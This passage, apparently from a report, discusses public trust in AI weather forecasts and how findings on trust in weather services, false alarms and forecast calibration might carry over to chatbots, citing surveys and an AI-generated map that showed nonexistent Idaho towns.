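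People may also welcome AI as a helper rather than as the forecaster. National Academies' *The Great Trust Deficit* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 74% of Americans think AI should play at least a small role in weather forecasting. In another survey, reported in Bitterman's *Preliminary analysis of AI quesions from WW25*, one respondent thought AI would be good for warnings but wanted experts to vet them first. In the September 2026 poll that Scribner reports, 55% said they trusted AI more after reading about GraphCast, an AI weather model, and its use in early warnings of hurricanes, floods and extreme heat.

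It is still unclear whether trust in a weather service extends to an AI model it adopts. The Met Office reports that over 80% of the public trust it. If about 40% would be confident using AI forecasts, then at least 40% trust the service but either would not be confident using them or do not know whether they would be. Trust in the service therefore does not automatically extend to the method. But the published results compare methods in general, so they don't measure how people would respond to an AI forecast that the Met Office had tested and issued under its own name. An experiment could test this by showing people the same forecast from the same service and varying only whether it mentions AI.

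Siegrist and Cvetkovich's results suggest that the service's name would affect trust. People know the weather well but know little about AI models, so they may rely on their opinion of whoever runs them. If the forecasts then proved good, people could come to rely on their own experience instead. Professional forecasters' trust in new AI tools seems to develop in a similar way. According to slides published by the National Academies, it grows gradually as they learn how a model works and where it fails, and as they get a chance to use it.

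Trust could also be affected in the other direction, with a faulty AI tool lowering trust in the service. Idaho Business Review's *‘Whata Bod’* (2026) describes an AI-generated National Weather Service map that showed towns in Idaho that do not exist. Chris Gloninger, a former television meteorologist, said such mistakes hurt public trust. Readers can spot an invented town at once, but few could tell whether the wind speeds on the map were sensible, and the invented towns are not evidence either way. Nobody appears to have measured how the map affected trust. In YouGov's poll the month before the article appeared, 69% of Americans rated the service as trustworthy and 3% as untrustworthy.

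### From a weather service to a chatbot

A weather service makes the same few kinds of prediction for decades. Its forecasters record hits, misses and false alarms, so anyone can compare public trust with the service's performance. A chatbot's record on one subject, or from an earlier model, may be of little use in predicting how good its next answer will be.

Feedback differs even more, because participants in the road-salting experiments saw the actual temperature every night, while chatbot users may never learn whether an answer was right. If they don't, neither errors nor later successes give them a reason to change how much they trust the chatbot. The false-alarm effect and Slovic's asymmetry may therefore apply mainly to mistakes that users can see, such as a fake reference, and hardly at all to plausible errors.

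The benefit of probabilities also depends on their accuracy. LeClerc generated the temperatures so that frost occurred about as often as the forecasts implied. If a chatbot said its answers had a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them were, it would lead users to trust it too much.

In two separate studies, residents' estimates of how often tornado warnings were false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate, even though tornadoes are far more noticeable than a wrong date in an essay. Telling chatbot users after each answer whether it was right would not be enough either. This is another reason to show users a track record for each kind of task, as Biswas and colleagues suggest.
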